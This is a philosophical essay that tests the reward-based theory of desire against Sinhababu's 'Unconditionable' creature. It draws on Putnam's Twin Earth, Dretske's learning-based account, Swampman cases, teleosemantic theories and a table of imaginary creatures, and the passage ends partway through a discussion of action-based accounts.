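
Suppose that Schroeder is right about all the neuroscience, and that a single burst of dopamine both moves a monkey to press the lever and makes it more likely to press next time. Suppose also that one monkey gets a drug that blocks only the strengthening of connections in its brain, as Nora's drug did for an afternoon, and another gets a drug that blocks only the effect on movement. The second monkey sits still when the light blinks, but being given juice still strengthens connections in its brain.

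A neuroscientist could describe everything that had happened in both monkeys and still not know which had stopped wanting juice. Finding that one system handles both motivation and learning is therefore not enough to establish which function makes its states desires.

If different parts of the brain handle motivation and learning, Schroeder faces a different difficulty. His argument starts from whatever causes the familiar effects of desire. If dopamine moves animals to act, but much of their learning from reward happens without it, then looking for the cause of action leads to a system whose main function may be motivation. He could stay with that system and give up the claim that its essential function is learning, or he could keep the link with learning and give up the claim that he has found the common cause of desire's effects. The experiments don't yet require him to choose, because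 dopamine still appears to reinforce actions in some circumstances.

No animal in these experiments is a full case of the Unconditionable. The poisoned rats learned but wouldn't seek food, which is nearly the opposite of Una's condition. The salt-deprived rats and the mice in the two-step game had intact reward systems and a history of learning from them. Even the mice without dopamine had not lost every means of reinforcement. Impairing dopamine disrupts one important learning signal, but nobody has shown that it removes all reinforcement learning from a brain. To build a real Una, a scientist would have to remove all of it from birth and leave motivation and feeling intact. This may be impossible in mammals because so much of their motivation also depends on dopamine, but that would be a fact about how mammals evolved.

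## Whether "desire" names a hidden kind, as "water" does

Suppose that a creature like Una is possible. Schroeder can agree that she crosses deserts for tea and is crushed when there is none, and still deny that she wants it. On his view, her state would resemble desire in every way that she or anyone else could notice, but have a different underlying nature. This reply is less desperate than it may sound, because many philosophers likewise deny that an imaginary liquid would be water if it looked and behaved like water but had a different chemical makeup.

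### What people drink on Twin Earth

In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) gives the liquid in Twin Earth's rivers a long chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ. People there call it "water", and Putnam (1975) adds in *The meaning of 'meaning'* that it tastes like water and quenches thirst. A crew from Earth would at first assume that the word meant the same on both planets. Putnam thinks that after analysing a sample, they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

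He then moves the story back to 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart. A man called Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth might have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings about what they drank. Putnam holds that Oscar was still talking about H2O and his double about XYZ. If someone had shipped a barrel of XYZ to Earth, Oscar would have mistakenly called it water.

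The way people teach the word makes it possible for Oscar to be wrong. Someone points to a glass and says "this is water", meaning that water is whatever is the same liquid as this and most of the other stuff people call water. Chemists have to find out which liquids are the same, and Putnam allows that they might later revise even their most confident answers. The lesson also assumes that the glass contains the same liquid as most of what people call water. If it turns out to contain gin, the teacher takes the lesson back, and what Putnam calls a "fallback" condition applies instead.

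On this account, clarity and wetness help us find water but don't define it. Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, draws a similar distinction for names. We might tell a child who Aristotle was by calling him Plato's most famous pupil. This description identifies him, but it isn't what "Aristotle" means, because he might never have met Plato. Kripke extends the point to natural kinds. We pick out tigers by their stripes and four legs, but a tiger that loses a leg is still a tiger.

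*Is Semantics Possible?* (Putnam 1970) considers defining a lemon as a member of a natural kind whose *normal* members have yellow peel and a tart taste. On this definition, a green lemon can still be a lemon. A reward theorist can similarly treat the depressed husband's desire for his wife's success as a real desire without most of the usual effects. Una's state would be the opposite, like a fruit that looks and tastes exactly like a lemon but isn't one.

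If Putnam and Kripke are right, scientists can discover necessary truths. Kripke distinguishes whether we can know something without investigating the world from whether it could have been otherwise. Nobody could have worked out that water is H2O by thinking about the word, but on their view, given that the stuff in our rivers is H2O, nothing else could be water anywhere.

### Two rules for "desire"

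Putnam points out that we could apply "water" to other possible worlds in two ways. We could go by the samples that people point to in each world, so that XYZ would be water on Twin Earth, or we could always go by our own samples. He thinks we go by our own. "Desire" leaves us a similar choice:

- **The role rule.** A creature's desires are whatever states cause its own purposeful actions, joys and disappointments.
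- **The sample rule.** A creature's desires are whatever states are of the same kind as the ones that cause ours.

Una has desires under the role rule. She has none under the sample rule if our own states form a kind because of the part they play in reinforcement learning.

In a passage Pober quotes, Arpaly and Schroeder say that intrinsic desires are "the things, whatever they turn out to be" that cause the actions, feelings and thoughts we associate with the word. This could fit either rule, because it doesn't specify whose actions and feelings they mean. But the necessity claim requires the sample rule, and Arpaly and Schroeder seem to intend that rule, since they use desire's familiar effects only to locate the kind.

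The sample rule works only if there is a definite answer to what makes another creature's state the same kind as ours. Some philosophers doubt that there is such an answer even for water. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Kripke's belief in essences is untenable, given how scientists classify things. It also argues that without essences, Putnam can't support his verdict about Twin Earth merely by saying that what "water" refers to depends on the world outside our heads.

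Arpaly and Schroeder don't commit to a particular theory of natural kinds. They ask only that the category be useful to scientists, which makes it easier to believe that desires are a natural kind but harder to conclude anything about Una. A scientist studying how habits form would have good reason to classify her separately from Nora, while one predicting who would turn up at the tea house would have good reason to group them together. To reach the necessity claim, Arpaly and Schroeder need to show that the first scientist's classification reveals what desire is, and usefulness alone can't show that.

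According to Pober, most other philosophers who use this method think of natural kinds as clusters of properties. On this view, the properties usually occur together because of some underlying mechanism. Una has most of the properties that go with desire but not the mechanism that produces them in us, and it isn't obvious which should count for more.

Our samples might also turn out not to share a single nature, just as what people call jade is two different minerals. Pober describes an argument by the philosopher Paul Griffiths that emotion is like this, because basic emotions, such as anger, have very different mechanisms from "higher" emotions. Griffiths concludes that scientists should stop treating emotion as one kind.

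If the brain systems that move us turned out to be separate from those that teach us, scientists might have to give up "desire" for the same reason. But hardly anyone would conclude that Nora had never wanted tea. We would probably still judge that she wanted it from how she acted and felt, and by that standard Una wants it too. Whether Una has desires would then depend on how Nora's brain works. That is surprising, though perhaps no more so than Putnam's claim that what Oscar meant in 1750 depended on chemistry he had never heard of.

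### Sinhababu's test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to defend a learning-based theory against the complaint that it sounds outlandish. One is to deny that a theory of desire must fit what we would say about desire before doing any science. The other is to claim that our ordinary idea of desire already allows that desires could be a natural kind that might lack their familiar features.

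Schroeder can't simply dismiss ordinary ideas about desire. In a remark Sinhababu quotes, Schroeder accepts that treating desires as a natural kind doesn't entitle us to "drag up any old entity" from a neuroscience journal and call it a desire. So it matters whether those ordinary ideas leave the nature of desire for scientists to discover, and Sinhababu designed his test to find out.

The corresponding test for water can be given to people who know no chemistry, by asking them to suppose that the liquid in our rivers is H2O and that this explains why it is clear and drinkable. If "water" works as Putnam thinks, they should agree that XYZ wouldn't be water. Sinhababu expects that people who suppose the same sort of thing about reward will still say that Una has desires. He concludes that desire "wears its essence on its sleeve", meaning that its power to move and please us is part of what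 it is, not just a clue to something hidden.

The argument has a gap, because Sinhababu doesn't share Putnam's intuition about water. He admits in a footnote that he would count some possible substances other than H2O as water. His own reactions therefore don't show a difference between the two words, since he would apply both on the basis of familiar features. To show that "desire" works differently from "water", he needs people who deny that XYZ is water but say that Una wants tea. There may be many such people, but he doesn't point to any.

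This gap doesn't help the reward theory much. If Sinhababu is right about water as well, the sample rule has lost its best example.

A reward theorist could also object that Sinhababu's story leaves out part of Schroeder's theory. The story includes a state of representing something as a reward, which can change people's dispositions and "also happens to explain" their motivation and pleasure. Someone could suppose all of this without accepting Schroeder's further claim that learning is what makes such states a single kind. If the story included that claim, more people might say that Una has no desires, but only because the story would already imply it.

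### Many ways to build a desire

Sinhababu has another reason to think that "desire" is unlike "water". Philosophers usually hold that a mental state could exist in very different physical forms, whereas water has to be H2O. He writes that a creature could have desires without organic molecules, neurons or a reward system.

A creature made of silicon could plausibly want things, but it might still need a reward system to do so. Pober explains that we define a reward system by its inputs, its outputs and the calculations that connect them, so it could be made of neurons or silicon. A reward theorist can therefore allow desires in any material that is organised in the right way. Sinhababu needs the stronger claim that minds organised differently can also have desires, which reward theorists deny.

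He admits that he has "no conclusive argument" against the possibility that the necessary conditions for desire depend on facts about the actual world. Other theories of this type would have to be assessed separately. But he thinks they look unpromising, because Schroeder built his theory in what seems the best way, by identifying desire with whatever explains motivation and pleasure.

This seems too quick. Suppose a theorist agreed with Schroeder that desires are states of the dopamine system, but took the system's essential function to be moving us towards things. This theory would also rest on scientific discoveries, but it could allow that Una has desires, as long as her own system had the same function. So if Una is a counterexample, she refutes the claim that learning is essential to desire, but not the idea that scientists could discover what desire is.

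### What the intuition is worth

The comments on Sinhababu's next post, *What desire is*, give further reason to doubt that everyone shares his intuition about Una. One commenter, who thinks disappointment is the brain's way of undoing associations it had formed, rejected his description of the creatures. On that view, the Unconditionable couldn't be disappointed.

Sinhababu thought that the Neutrals, imaginary creatures who act as we do but feel no pleasure or displeasure, had no desires. Another commenter had "no reluctance" in saying that they did. Sinhababu replied that this worried him, since he had meant the case as a test of intuition. People may agree more readily about the Unconditionable, who do have feelings, but the exchange gives us reason not to assume that everyone shares our reaction to an imaginary creature.

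A good survey would ask about both water and desire. Some participants would read about XYZ and Una without any science, while others would first learn what water is made of and how reward works in the brain. If learning the chemistry made people stop calling XYZ "water", but learning the neuroscience didn't stop them from saying that Una wants tea, this would support Sinhababu's claim that the words work differently.

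The researchers would also have to check that people had understood the story. Readers may automatically assume that Una learns from her disappointment as we do, and their answers would then be about a different creature. It would also help to vary the wording, because people might say that Una "wants" tea but hesitate to say she "desires" it or "cares about" it.

Even a clear result might not settle what desire is. Putnam admits he can't tell an elm from a beech, but he thinks his word "elm" still refers to elms because other people can tell the difference. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. Most people who wear gold rings rely on experts in the same way, so surveying them would be a poor way to find out what gold is. But Putnam says "chair" doesn't depend on experts like this.

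"Desire" seems closer to "chair" than to "water". Suppose a scan found no connection between tea and Nora's reward system, although she makes tea, enjoys it and misses it when she can't have it. She would probably doubt the theory behind the scan before she doubted that she wanted tea. A friend might convince us that we don't really want a job we applied for, but they would be going by our behaviour and feelings, such as how long we put off the application and how relieved we were to be turned down.

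A reward theorist could reply that we may come to defer to scientists about desire as neuroscience improves. Putnam thinks that even "water" didn't depend on experts before chemistry, although it already referred to H2O. So our present lack of deference doesn't prove that desire has no hidden nature, but it makes it harder to claim that our ordinary use of the word already leaves the matter to scientists.

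### The charge of chauvinism

Philosophers including Ned Block and Sydney Shoemaker have discussed whether some theories of mind are chauvinistic, meaning that they use human psychology to define mental states for every creature. The reader who raised this charge in reply to Neil the Ethical Werewolf compared such chauvinism to denying people equal rights because of the colour of their skin, since a trivial difference shouldn't decide whether someone has beliefs or desires.

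The reward theory isn't chauvinistic about materials or species, since a Martian or a machine could have the right kind of reward system. A reward theorist can also point out that every theory of desire has to exclude something. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C, but few people think it wants the room to be warm. We can call the theory chauvinistic for excluding Una only if we have some reason to think the difference between her and us is trivial.

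We can judge this by making the difference between Nora and Una smaller. Suppose Nora's learning rate was one in a million and she gave her café an initial value of 0.5. If she had a perfect cup of tea there every day, worth 1, the value would rise to only 0.51 after 20,000 cups, or about 55 years. She would seem as incapable of forming habits as Una. Yet the reward theory implies that this Nora wants tea and Una doesn't.

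A reward theorist could reply that natural kinds often have sharp boundaries. An atom with 79 protons is gold, and one with 80 is mercury. But the extra proton greatly changes how the atom behaves, while the difference between Una and the slow Nora has almost no effect in a lifetime. The theorist would have to say that having the machinery is what matters, however little it does.

He could also say that he isn't being unfair to Una, because he doesn't deny that her aims matter. We don't insult the people of Twin Earth by saying they have no water, since XYZ meets their needs just as well. Perhaps Una has a state that isn't desire but is just as important to her. This is a good reply to the comparison with skin colour, but it makes the reward theory less interesting. If another state can matter in all the ways that desire does, it is no longer clear why we should care so much which creatures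 have desires.

### Positions in between

One compromise is to use the role rule to define desire and the reward system to explain it in mammals. Pober allows for a theory limited to humans and other mammals, and he admits he prefers the view that mental states are, by definition, the typical causes of their familiar effects. Una's state typically has those effects, so on this view she could have desires even though she has no reward system.

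Pober doesn't draw this conclusion, and he thinks his theory is also compatible with Arpaly and Schroeder's view. It also isn't enough for him to define the reward system by its function, because learning is part of that function and Una lacks it. But if he limited his theory to mammals, he could keep everything he says about addiction, because it concerns human beings.

Desires might also be a natural kind whose nature isn't hidden. The reader who raised the charge of chauvinism thinks Sinhababu confuses being a natural kind with having a hidden nature. Whether a category is a natural kind depends on whether it belongs in scientific laws and supports predictions about new cases, not on how easily we can know its nature.

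Unlike ordinary colour words, "grue" is a poor basis for prediction. Philosophers invented it to cover things examined before a certain date and found to be green, and everything else that is blue. Every emerald examined before that date has been grue, but we shouldn't expect the others to be, since they would have to be blue. "Desire" supports predictions much better. If we know that Una wants tea, we can predict that she will change course when she hears of a nearer tea house and be delighted when she arrives. We can't predict that she will form a habit of going there, but no category supports every prediction.

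The reader admits that this view of natural kinds is controversial. If it is correct, Una has desires, and Arpaly and Schroeder are right that desires are a natural kind. Their argument would still fail, because it also depends on the premise that something other than desires' familiar effects makes them a kind.

A theorist could also keep the part of the reward theory about value and drop the part about learning, for example by counting Una's disappointment as a reward signal. Pober mentions that scientists have other definitions of "reward" and finds some of them more plausible than the one based on learning. If one of these definitions required valuing but not learning, a theory of desire based on it could imply that Una wants tea.

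The difficulty for this theory is explaining what makes something in a creature's mind a value, if not its contribution to learning. The obvious answer is that values are whatever moves the creature to act and makes it pleased or disappointed. That is very close to Sinhababu's definition of desire, so the compromise would give him most of what he wants.

### Whether the dispute is only about a word

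Sinhababu suggests that "desire" may express two concepts, one that covers every conative state and one that covers only those with a certain connection to feeling. Una's state fits both. A sense of "desire" that excluded her state would have to be defined partly in terms of learning, and everyday speech shows little sign of such a sense. But scientists could introduce one, just as botanists use "fruit" in a sense that includes tomatoes, which a cook might not call fruit.

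Suppose Schroeder and Sinhababu called a state an *R-desire* if it constituted something as a reward, and an *M-desire* if it moved its owner to act and was connected to pleasure in the usual way. They could agree that Nora has both towards tea and that Una has only an M-desire. If they then disagreed only about which state should be called "desire", their dispute would be verbal.

They would still have something to argue about, because Arpaly and Schroeder make praise and blame depend on what people's intrinsic desires show about them. Suppose Una takes a traveller's last flask of water in the desert, knowing that he will die without it, because she wants to make tea. If only R-desires count, she deserves no blame. She would also deserve no praise if she gave the traveller her own flask, went thirsty, and was overjoyed to hear that he had survived.

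Both verdicts are hard to believe. Arpaly and Schroeder could avoid them by allowing M-desires to count, but then a state with no connection to learning could have the moral significance they assign to desire. They could instead excuse Una for another reason, such as that she was born with her deepest concerns and bad experiences could never reform them. But that would be a claim about what makes someone responsible, and they would still need to explain why she couldn't want the tea.

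## Whether a desire must have been shaped by past learning

One might also deny that Una wants tea because nothing in her past taught her to go after it. The philosopher Fred Dretske didn't discuss the Unconditionable, but his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) supports this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schroeder developed his theory from one of its chapters. Dretske's main question was how people's beliefs and desires can affect what they do, when nerves and muscles seem to fully explain their behavior. He answered that beliefs and desires affect behavior through learning.

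### What starts a movement and what set it up

In *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, Lockery and Stich (1989) describe a man who walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes he can get one there. A biologist could explain the same movements by electrical impulses travelling from his brain to his legs. If that explanation is complete, his desire for a drink seems to add nothing to it.

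Dretske thinks the two explanations answer different questions. Suppose a friend's garage door opens whenever the day gets hot. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. The heat is the *triggering cause*. Perhaps the friend wired the thermostat to the door to let the dog out in warm weather. That is the *structuring cause*, which explains why heat opens the door. Dretske's own example, in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, is a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but the hardware and programming are its structuring causes. He holds that explaining an action by someone's reasons gives a structuring cause.

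A person wired the thermostat, so Dretske needed something that could wire up an animal without a designer. He chose reward. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on:

1. Some state of the rat's brain, C, occurs when the light is on. Dretske says that C *indicates* the light, much as a wide tree ring indicates a year of good growth. At first, C has no effect on the rat's paws.
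2. Sooner or later, the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives.
3. The food strengthens the link between C and pressing. It does so because C goes with the light, since pressing in the dark gets the rat nothing.
4. C now has the function of indicating the light, and Dretske counts it as a belief, or at least a simple forerunner of one.

Desire comes in at the third step, because food can strengthen the link only in an animal that food affects in this way. Ludwig (1993) explains in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that Dretske identifies a "pure desire" for food with the tendency for food to build such links. This is close to Schroeder's definition, but Dretske also claims that a desire can explain what the rat does now only if it helped set up the connection that makes the rat do it.

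### Why instinct doesn't count

Some moths dive when they hear a bat. The sound produces an inner state that indicates a bat, the state causes the dive, and the moth's ancestors survived because of this connection. Dretske still denies that the moth dives for a reason, because its wiring came from its genes and would be the same whatever the inner state had indicated during the moth's life. The moth would still dive if every bat disappeared and a harmless machine made the same noise.

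Natural selection favoured moths with this wiring, but Dretske thinks this explains only why such moths are common. The philosopher Elliott Sober gives a similar example. If a school admits children to a class only if they can already read, its policy explains why everyone in the class can read, but not why Sam, one of the children, can. That probably has more to do with his parents. The philosopher Karen Neander objected that natural selection, unlike an admissions policy, also affects which traits arise later, because the survivors of one generation are the starting point for the next generation's mutations. Without earlier selection, this moth's wiring would probably never have arisen.

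Una was born fully formed, and drinking tea has never strengthened her tendency to walk to the tea house. On Dretske's account, her walk is therefore an elaborate instinct. He would also have to reject Sinhababu's description of her as having beliefs, because he thinks beliefs get their content from the same kind of learning. Schroeder can accept that Una believes there is tea across the desert and deny only that she wants it.

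This is hard to accept, because Una isn't much like a moth. She changes course whenever she gets news about the tea house. Such behaviour seems to distinguish acting for reasons from instinct. If it does, it shouldn't matter how she gained this ability.

### Otto and the new reward system

Dretske judges Una by her history, while Schroeder judges her by what she can do now. Their theories therefore have different implications for Otto, who lost his reward system to an illness. On Schroeder's reward theory, the illness ended Otto's desires. But Otto still goes to his café because going there used to get him good tea. On Dretske's account, he can therefore go there for a reason, while Una goes to her tea house by instinct, even though she can learn at least as much from reward as he now can.

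The opposite change also distinguishes the theories. Suppose a surgeon gave Una a working reward system overnight, set up so that tea was a reward for her. The reward theory implies that she would want tea when she woke up. Dretske would say that her walk to the tea house that morning was still an instinct, because no reward had yet shaped it.

Otto's case raises a difficulty for Dretske. If a pure desire for tea is a tendency for tea to build new links, Otto no longer has that desire. Dretske could say that the desire Otto had when he learned to take the walk explains why he takes it now. But if a neighbour asked why Otto was putting on his coat, it would be strange to answer that he had wanted tea last year.

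### Actions that nothing has rewarded

Reward seems best suited to explaining habits, and people do many things that aren't habits. Ludwig considers someone who believes that another person has insulted him. If he is timid, he may do nothing, but if he angers easily, he may insult the person back, hit them or start planning their downfall. What he does depends on everything else he believes and wants, so reward could not have linked the belief to any single movement. Likewise, if Nora hears that her tea is now in the right-hand cupboard, she reaches right, even though reaching right has never got her any tea.

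Dretske (1996) replied to another critic, Andrew Melnyk, in *How Reasons Explain Behaviour*. He admitted that he hadn't extended his account to novel behaviour, but said that it could be extended and that a later chapter of the book was about this. The extension would have to let states that reward has shaped combine to produce movements that reward hasn't shaped. Ludwig doubts that this can work. Reward can strengthen a link between a state and a movement, but it is unclear how it could train a state to combine sensibly with whatever other beliefs and desires are present.

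Even if the extension works, it weakens the case against Una, because it would mean that Nora can reach into the right-hand cupboard for a reason although no reward has shaped that action. Nora and Una would then differ only in how they acquired the states that combine to produce the action. Dretske would need to explain why this difference matters so much when the states now combine in the same way.

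Ludwig's other main objection is that C acquires the function of indicating the light only once it has come to cause pressing, so that function can't be what made it cause pressing. C came to cause pressing because it accompanied the light during training. Someone might reply that when we mention C's function, we are referring to this earlier fact. Ludwig finds this implausible, and thinks it would also leave unexplained why we don't just cite the earlier fact.

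A complete history of an animal's learning may not settle what its states are about. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, describes a dog, Fido, whose owner beats him when drunk. Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears his owner fumbling with the lock. The inner state that sends him there indicates a sound, but it also indicates that his owner is drunk, that his owner is in a nasty mood, and that Fido will get a beating if he stays. Stich can't tell which of these the state has the function of indicating.

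Stich and Ludwig both concentrate on belief, but Ludwig thinks that objections like his own apply to desire too, and Stich's example can be adapted to it. Fido's training might have given him an aversion to pain, to beatings or to his owner when drunk. If he has always encountered these together, it is hard to see how we could tell from his past which one he is averse to. Michael Bratman's *Dretske's Desires* (1990), from the same symposium as Stich's paper, discusses the theory's account of desire.

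### A duplicate without a past

Donald Davidson (1987) imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and the tree's molecules happen to form an exact copy of him, which philosophers call Swampman. Swampman walks to Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends, but Davidson believed that it has no thoughts because it has no history.

Suppose the lightning copies Nora instead, and the copy goes into the kitchen and puts the kettle on. The copy's reward system is exactly like Nora's, so the reward theory implies that the copy wants tea, as long as she can represent tea without ever having come across any. Dretske has to say that the copy isn't acting for a reason when she puts the kettle on, because she has never learned anything.

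He accepted this kind of result. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), he imagined lightning in a junkyard assembling a copy of his old Toyota. If the copy's fuel gauge didn't respond to the amount of fuel in the tank, he thought, we couldn't call the gauge broken, because nothing had given it the function of measuring fuel. This is plausible for the gauge, but the copy of Nora changes her plans when she finds that the milk is off, and we can explain why without knowing what any part of her is for.

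Ludwig asks us to suppose we are convinced that someone has existed for exactly five minutes. He thinks we would still be comfortable explaining that person's actions by the person's reasons, and that this is clearest if we imagine being the person. If Nora learned that she was the copy, she would be astonished, but she probably wouldn't conclude that she hadn't wanted the tea she was pouring. Ludwig doesn't rest his case on this intuition, and Dretske could reject it. It still counts against Dretske's account, since we don't usually think we are asking about someone's training when we ask for their reasons.

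The copy isn't a counterexample to the reward theory, because she can learn from reward but hasn't done so yet. Someone who thinks the copy wants tea rejects Dretske's requirement but could still agree with Schroeder about Una.

### Letting evolution do the teaching

Daniel Dennett thinks that natural selection can give a state its meaning as well as learning can. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes a vending machine built to detect American quarters and then shipped to Panama, where some of the local coins set off exactly the same inner state. The machine has learned nothing when it first accepts one of these coins. That acceptance is correct if the owner of a soft-drink franchise there chose the machine because it could detect the local coins. If the machine got there by coincidence, the acceptance means nothing, although the machine will have a new function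 as soon as someone finds it useful and puts it to work.

Dretske could agree about the machine, because he thinks machines have meaning only in a borrowed sense. But Dennett applies the same rules to people. He imagines someone who wants to live until 2401 and designs a robot to hibernate in, which has to find energy and avoid danger for four centuries. The designer would give the robot aims that served his own survival. Dennett thinks natural selection gave us our aims in much the same way, because they helped our genes to survive. If our inborn aims can be real, the fact that Una was born with hers doesn't show that they aren't.

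Ruth Millikan (1984) and David Papineau (1987) turn this idea into a theory of desire. On their accounts, a desire is a state with the biological function of producing actions that bring about a certain result. A function in this sense is an effect that explains why natural selection kept a trait, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. A desire can have this function even when it produces no action, just as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood.

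The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that favours these accounts over simpler action-based theories. A tennis player believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and the belief makes him so nervous that he serves that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will cause a double fault, but he doesn't want one. Millikan and Papineau can explain why he doesn't, because causing double faults isn't the function of such a belief.

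They also have to account for desires that no ancestor had, such as a desire to see a particular film. They could say that learning selects such desires, but *Learning and Selection* (2008) argues that many learning processes aren't selection processes at all. Millikan's answer is that a new desire could get its function from the mechanism that produced it. Her example is a chameleon, whose skin may form a pattern that no chameleon has had before. The pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because evolution selected the mechanism that matches skin to surroundings.

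If the Unconditionable evolved because states like Una's got their ancestors what they needed, then on these accounts Una wants tea. If they all appeared by chance, the first generation wants nothing, but natural selection will eventually give their states a function if those states help them survive and breed. Una's great-great-granddaughter could then cross the desert wanting tea, beside a founder of the species who was exactly like her but didn't want any. Dennett asks how long a track record the vending machine needs before its function changes, and we can ask the same about the states of the Unconditionable. He thinks that no deeper fact settles such cases, and that we have to decide how best to describe them.

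In 2001, Papineau replied to the Swampman example by comparing his theory to the discovery that water is H2O. He argued that an imaginary duplicate no more refutes his theory than an imaginary liquid refutes that discovery. He could say the same about the founders, but his reply depends on "desire" working the way "water" does.

### Preferences that nobody had to learn

In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett explains how evolution could have produced something like desire, but he doesn't define desire by its history. He calls his minimal version of desire a preference. Preferences rank an animal's available actions by what it is likely to gain and lose from each, given what it detects about its surroundings and its own needs.

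To explain why animals would need them, he imagines an animal built like a Swiss Army knife, with a separate body part for every activity. Its activities would never compete for the same part, but it would be enormous and would carry many parts it hardly ever used. Real animals use the same limbs for many purposes. A dog can't walk and scratch at the same time, so something has to settle which it does. Simple reflexes can do this, but an animal will usually do better if the choice depends on how much each action is worth to it.

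An animal can respond usefully without having a preference. Giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter, including the eggs of other sea slugs, but while laying their own eggs they release a hormone that stops their mouths from moving, so they don't eat them. Una, by contrast, compares the tea house with the well and chooses between them based on the strength of her desires and the probability of satisfying them.

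Spurrett writes that learning by reinforcement requires preferences, because reinforcement involves evaluating results, but that a creature could have preferences without any capacity for individual learning. A reward theorist could accept that reinforcement requires evaluation and say that this evaluation is what the theory means by constituting something as a reward. But the theorist would still have to explain why the same kind of evaluation isn't a desire when it guides choices without producing learning.

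Spurrett's main evidence is computer programs that choose well without any model of the world. These programs learn by reinforcement, so they are more like Max, who kept reaching for the wrong cupboard, than like Una. They support his main conclusion, that preferences could have evolved before beliefs, but they don't show that preferences can work without learning. That claim depends on his definition, which doesn't require an animal to have learned its rankings.

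If the Unconditionable evolved, Spurrett can explain why they would have preferences. If they appeared by chance, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that their rankings suited their needs. But they would still have preferences on his definition, which depends on how a creature chooses now.

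## Cases that remove motivation or feeling, and the accounts of desire they support

The Unconditionable act and feel much as we do but can't learn from reward. Other imaginary creatures lack motivation or feeling instead. Sinhababu invented two of them. The philosopher Galen Strawson described two more in *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Warren Quinn described one in 1993, and one comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

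| Case | Motivation | Feeling | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Unconditionable (Sinhababu) | They act on beliefs about how to get things | Much like ours | None |
| The Creatures of Habit (Sinhababu) | Only tics; beliefs about how to get things never move them | Left open | Like ours |
| The Neutrals (Sinhababu) | Like ours | Their motivation has no link to pleasure or displeasure | Not mentioned, but presumably like ours |
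| The Weather Watchers (Strawson) | They can't act; left open whether they would try to if they thought they could | Delight, frustration and wistfulness | Left open |
| The Aldebaranians (Strawson) | They move as if pursuing goals | None; left open what prevents it | Left open |
| Radioman (Quinn) | He turns on any radio he sees turned off | No pleasure in doing so | Left open |
| The sunshine creature (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) | None | None | Sunny days drive its learning |

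Strawson and Quinn weren't writing about reinforcement, so we can't tell from their descriptions what the reward theory implies about their creatures. The Weather Watchers are rooted to the ground, but sunsets could still sharpen their eyesight through reward, much as success trains a Braille reader's touch. The theory implies that they want to see sunsets if and only if this learning occurs, even if they watch the same sunsets with equal delight either way.

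### Learning without wanting

The Creatures of Habit are a counterexample to the sufficiency claim, that constituting an outcome as a reward is enough for desiring it. These creatures twitch and jerk without meaning to. Suppose one of them, Hob, twitches his shoulder just before someone happens to hand him a cup of tea. Tea is a reward for Hob in the technical sense, so he twitches more often. After a year of such coincidences, he twitches all day. Hob also believes that he could get tea by ringing a bell, but such beliefs don't influence what he does, so he would ring it only if bell-ringing happened to be one of his tics.

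According to the reward theory, Hob wants tea. In the original post by Neil the Ethical Werewolf, Sinhababu judges that such creatures have no desires, and a reader agrees.

A reward theorist could try to make Hob's desire more plausible by approaching it in stages. If Nora became completely paralysed, she would still want tea. If she then became so depressed that tea no longer pleased her, we might say that she still wanted it but was too ill to enjoy it. The only part of her desire left would be its connection to learning, which Hob has too. But at each stage we may be relying on something that Hob lacks. Nora would reach for the cup if she weren't paralysed, and would presumably enjoy the tea if she recovered from her depression, whereas Hob can already move and has no illness to recover from.

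The story doesn't settle whether Hob enjoys his tea. Sinhababu says only that the creatures' mental lives are "largely unlike ours". If Hob is delighted when tea arrives and miserable when it doesn't, someone who ties desire to pleasure will say he wants the tea. To test the role of learning by itself, we need a creature without such feelings.

### A creature that can neither move nor feel

The sunshine creature can represent the weather and learn from reward, but by its nature it can't move or feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that on a learning-based theory it could still want sunny days, even though it wouldn't be pleased by sunshine or bothered by clouds and would have no inclination to do anything about the weather.

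Reward could train only the creature's perception and thought. Each time the sun came out, a signal might strengthen whatever pattern of attention came just before, until the creature became very good at spotting a thinning cloud. If rain produced the signal instead, the creature would become good at spotting approaching rain. It would be strange to say that it wanted sun in the first case and rain in the second, when the only difference was which weather trained its attention.

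According to the encyclopedia, Andrew Brook and Noa Latham both made versions of this criticism in 2006, in a symposium on *Three Faces of Desire* in the journal *Dialogue*. Schroeder replied to his critics in the same issue. In his encyclopedia entry, he defends his theory by arguing that our unscientific ideas about desire needn't settle what counts as a desire, and he needs the same defence for Una.

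The comparison with water helps him more here than it does with Una. Ice isn't wet and nobody can drink steam, but many people would call both water because they are H2O. So a hidden nature can sometimes make something a member of a kind even when it lacks the familiar features. But ice becomes wet and drinkable as soon as it melts, whereas the sunshine creature wouldn't act or feel unless someone rebuilt it.

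The title of Latham's paper, *Three Compatible Theories of Desire*, suggests another response: theories based on action, pleasure and reward may not have to compete. For example, a theory of what we mean by "desire" could be about action, while a theory of how human brains produce desires could be about reward. But if Schroeder accepted this division, he would have no reason to say that the sunshine creature wants anything.

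None of this settles whether Una has desires. Railton, who makes learning, feeling and motivation all parts of desire, would deny that Una, Hob or the sunshine creature wants anything. Someone else could say that all three have desires, because learning from reward is one way to want things and acting on aims is another. So Schroeder could give up the sufficiency claim and still be right that Una wants nothing, but he would have to say that desire requires learning from reward and something more.

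### Dispositions to act

On the simplest action-based account, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. The encyclopedia's objection is that, on this account, a woman who tends to stutter would want to stutter. Hob would also want tea if his shoulder kept knocking the switch of a tea machine. Philosophers commonly avoid this by adding belief, so that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about.

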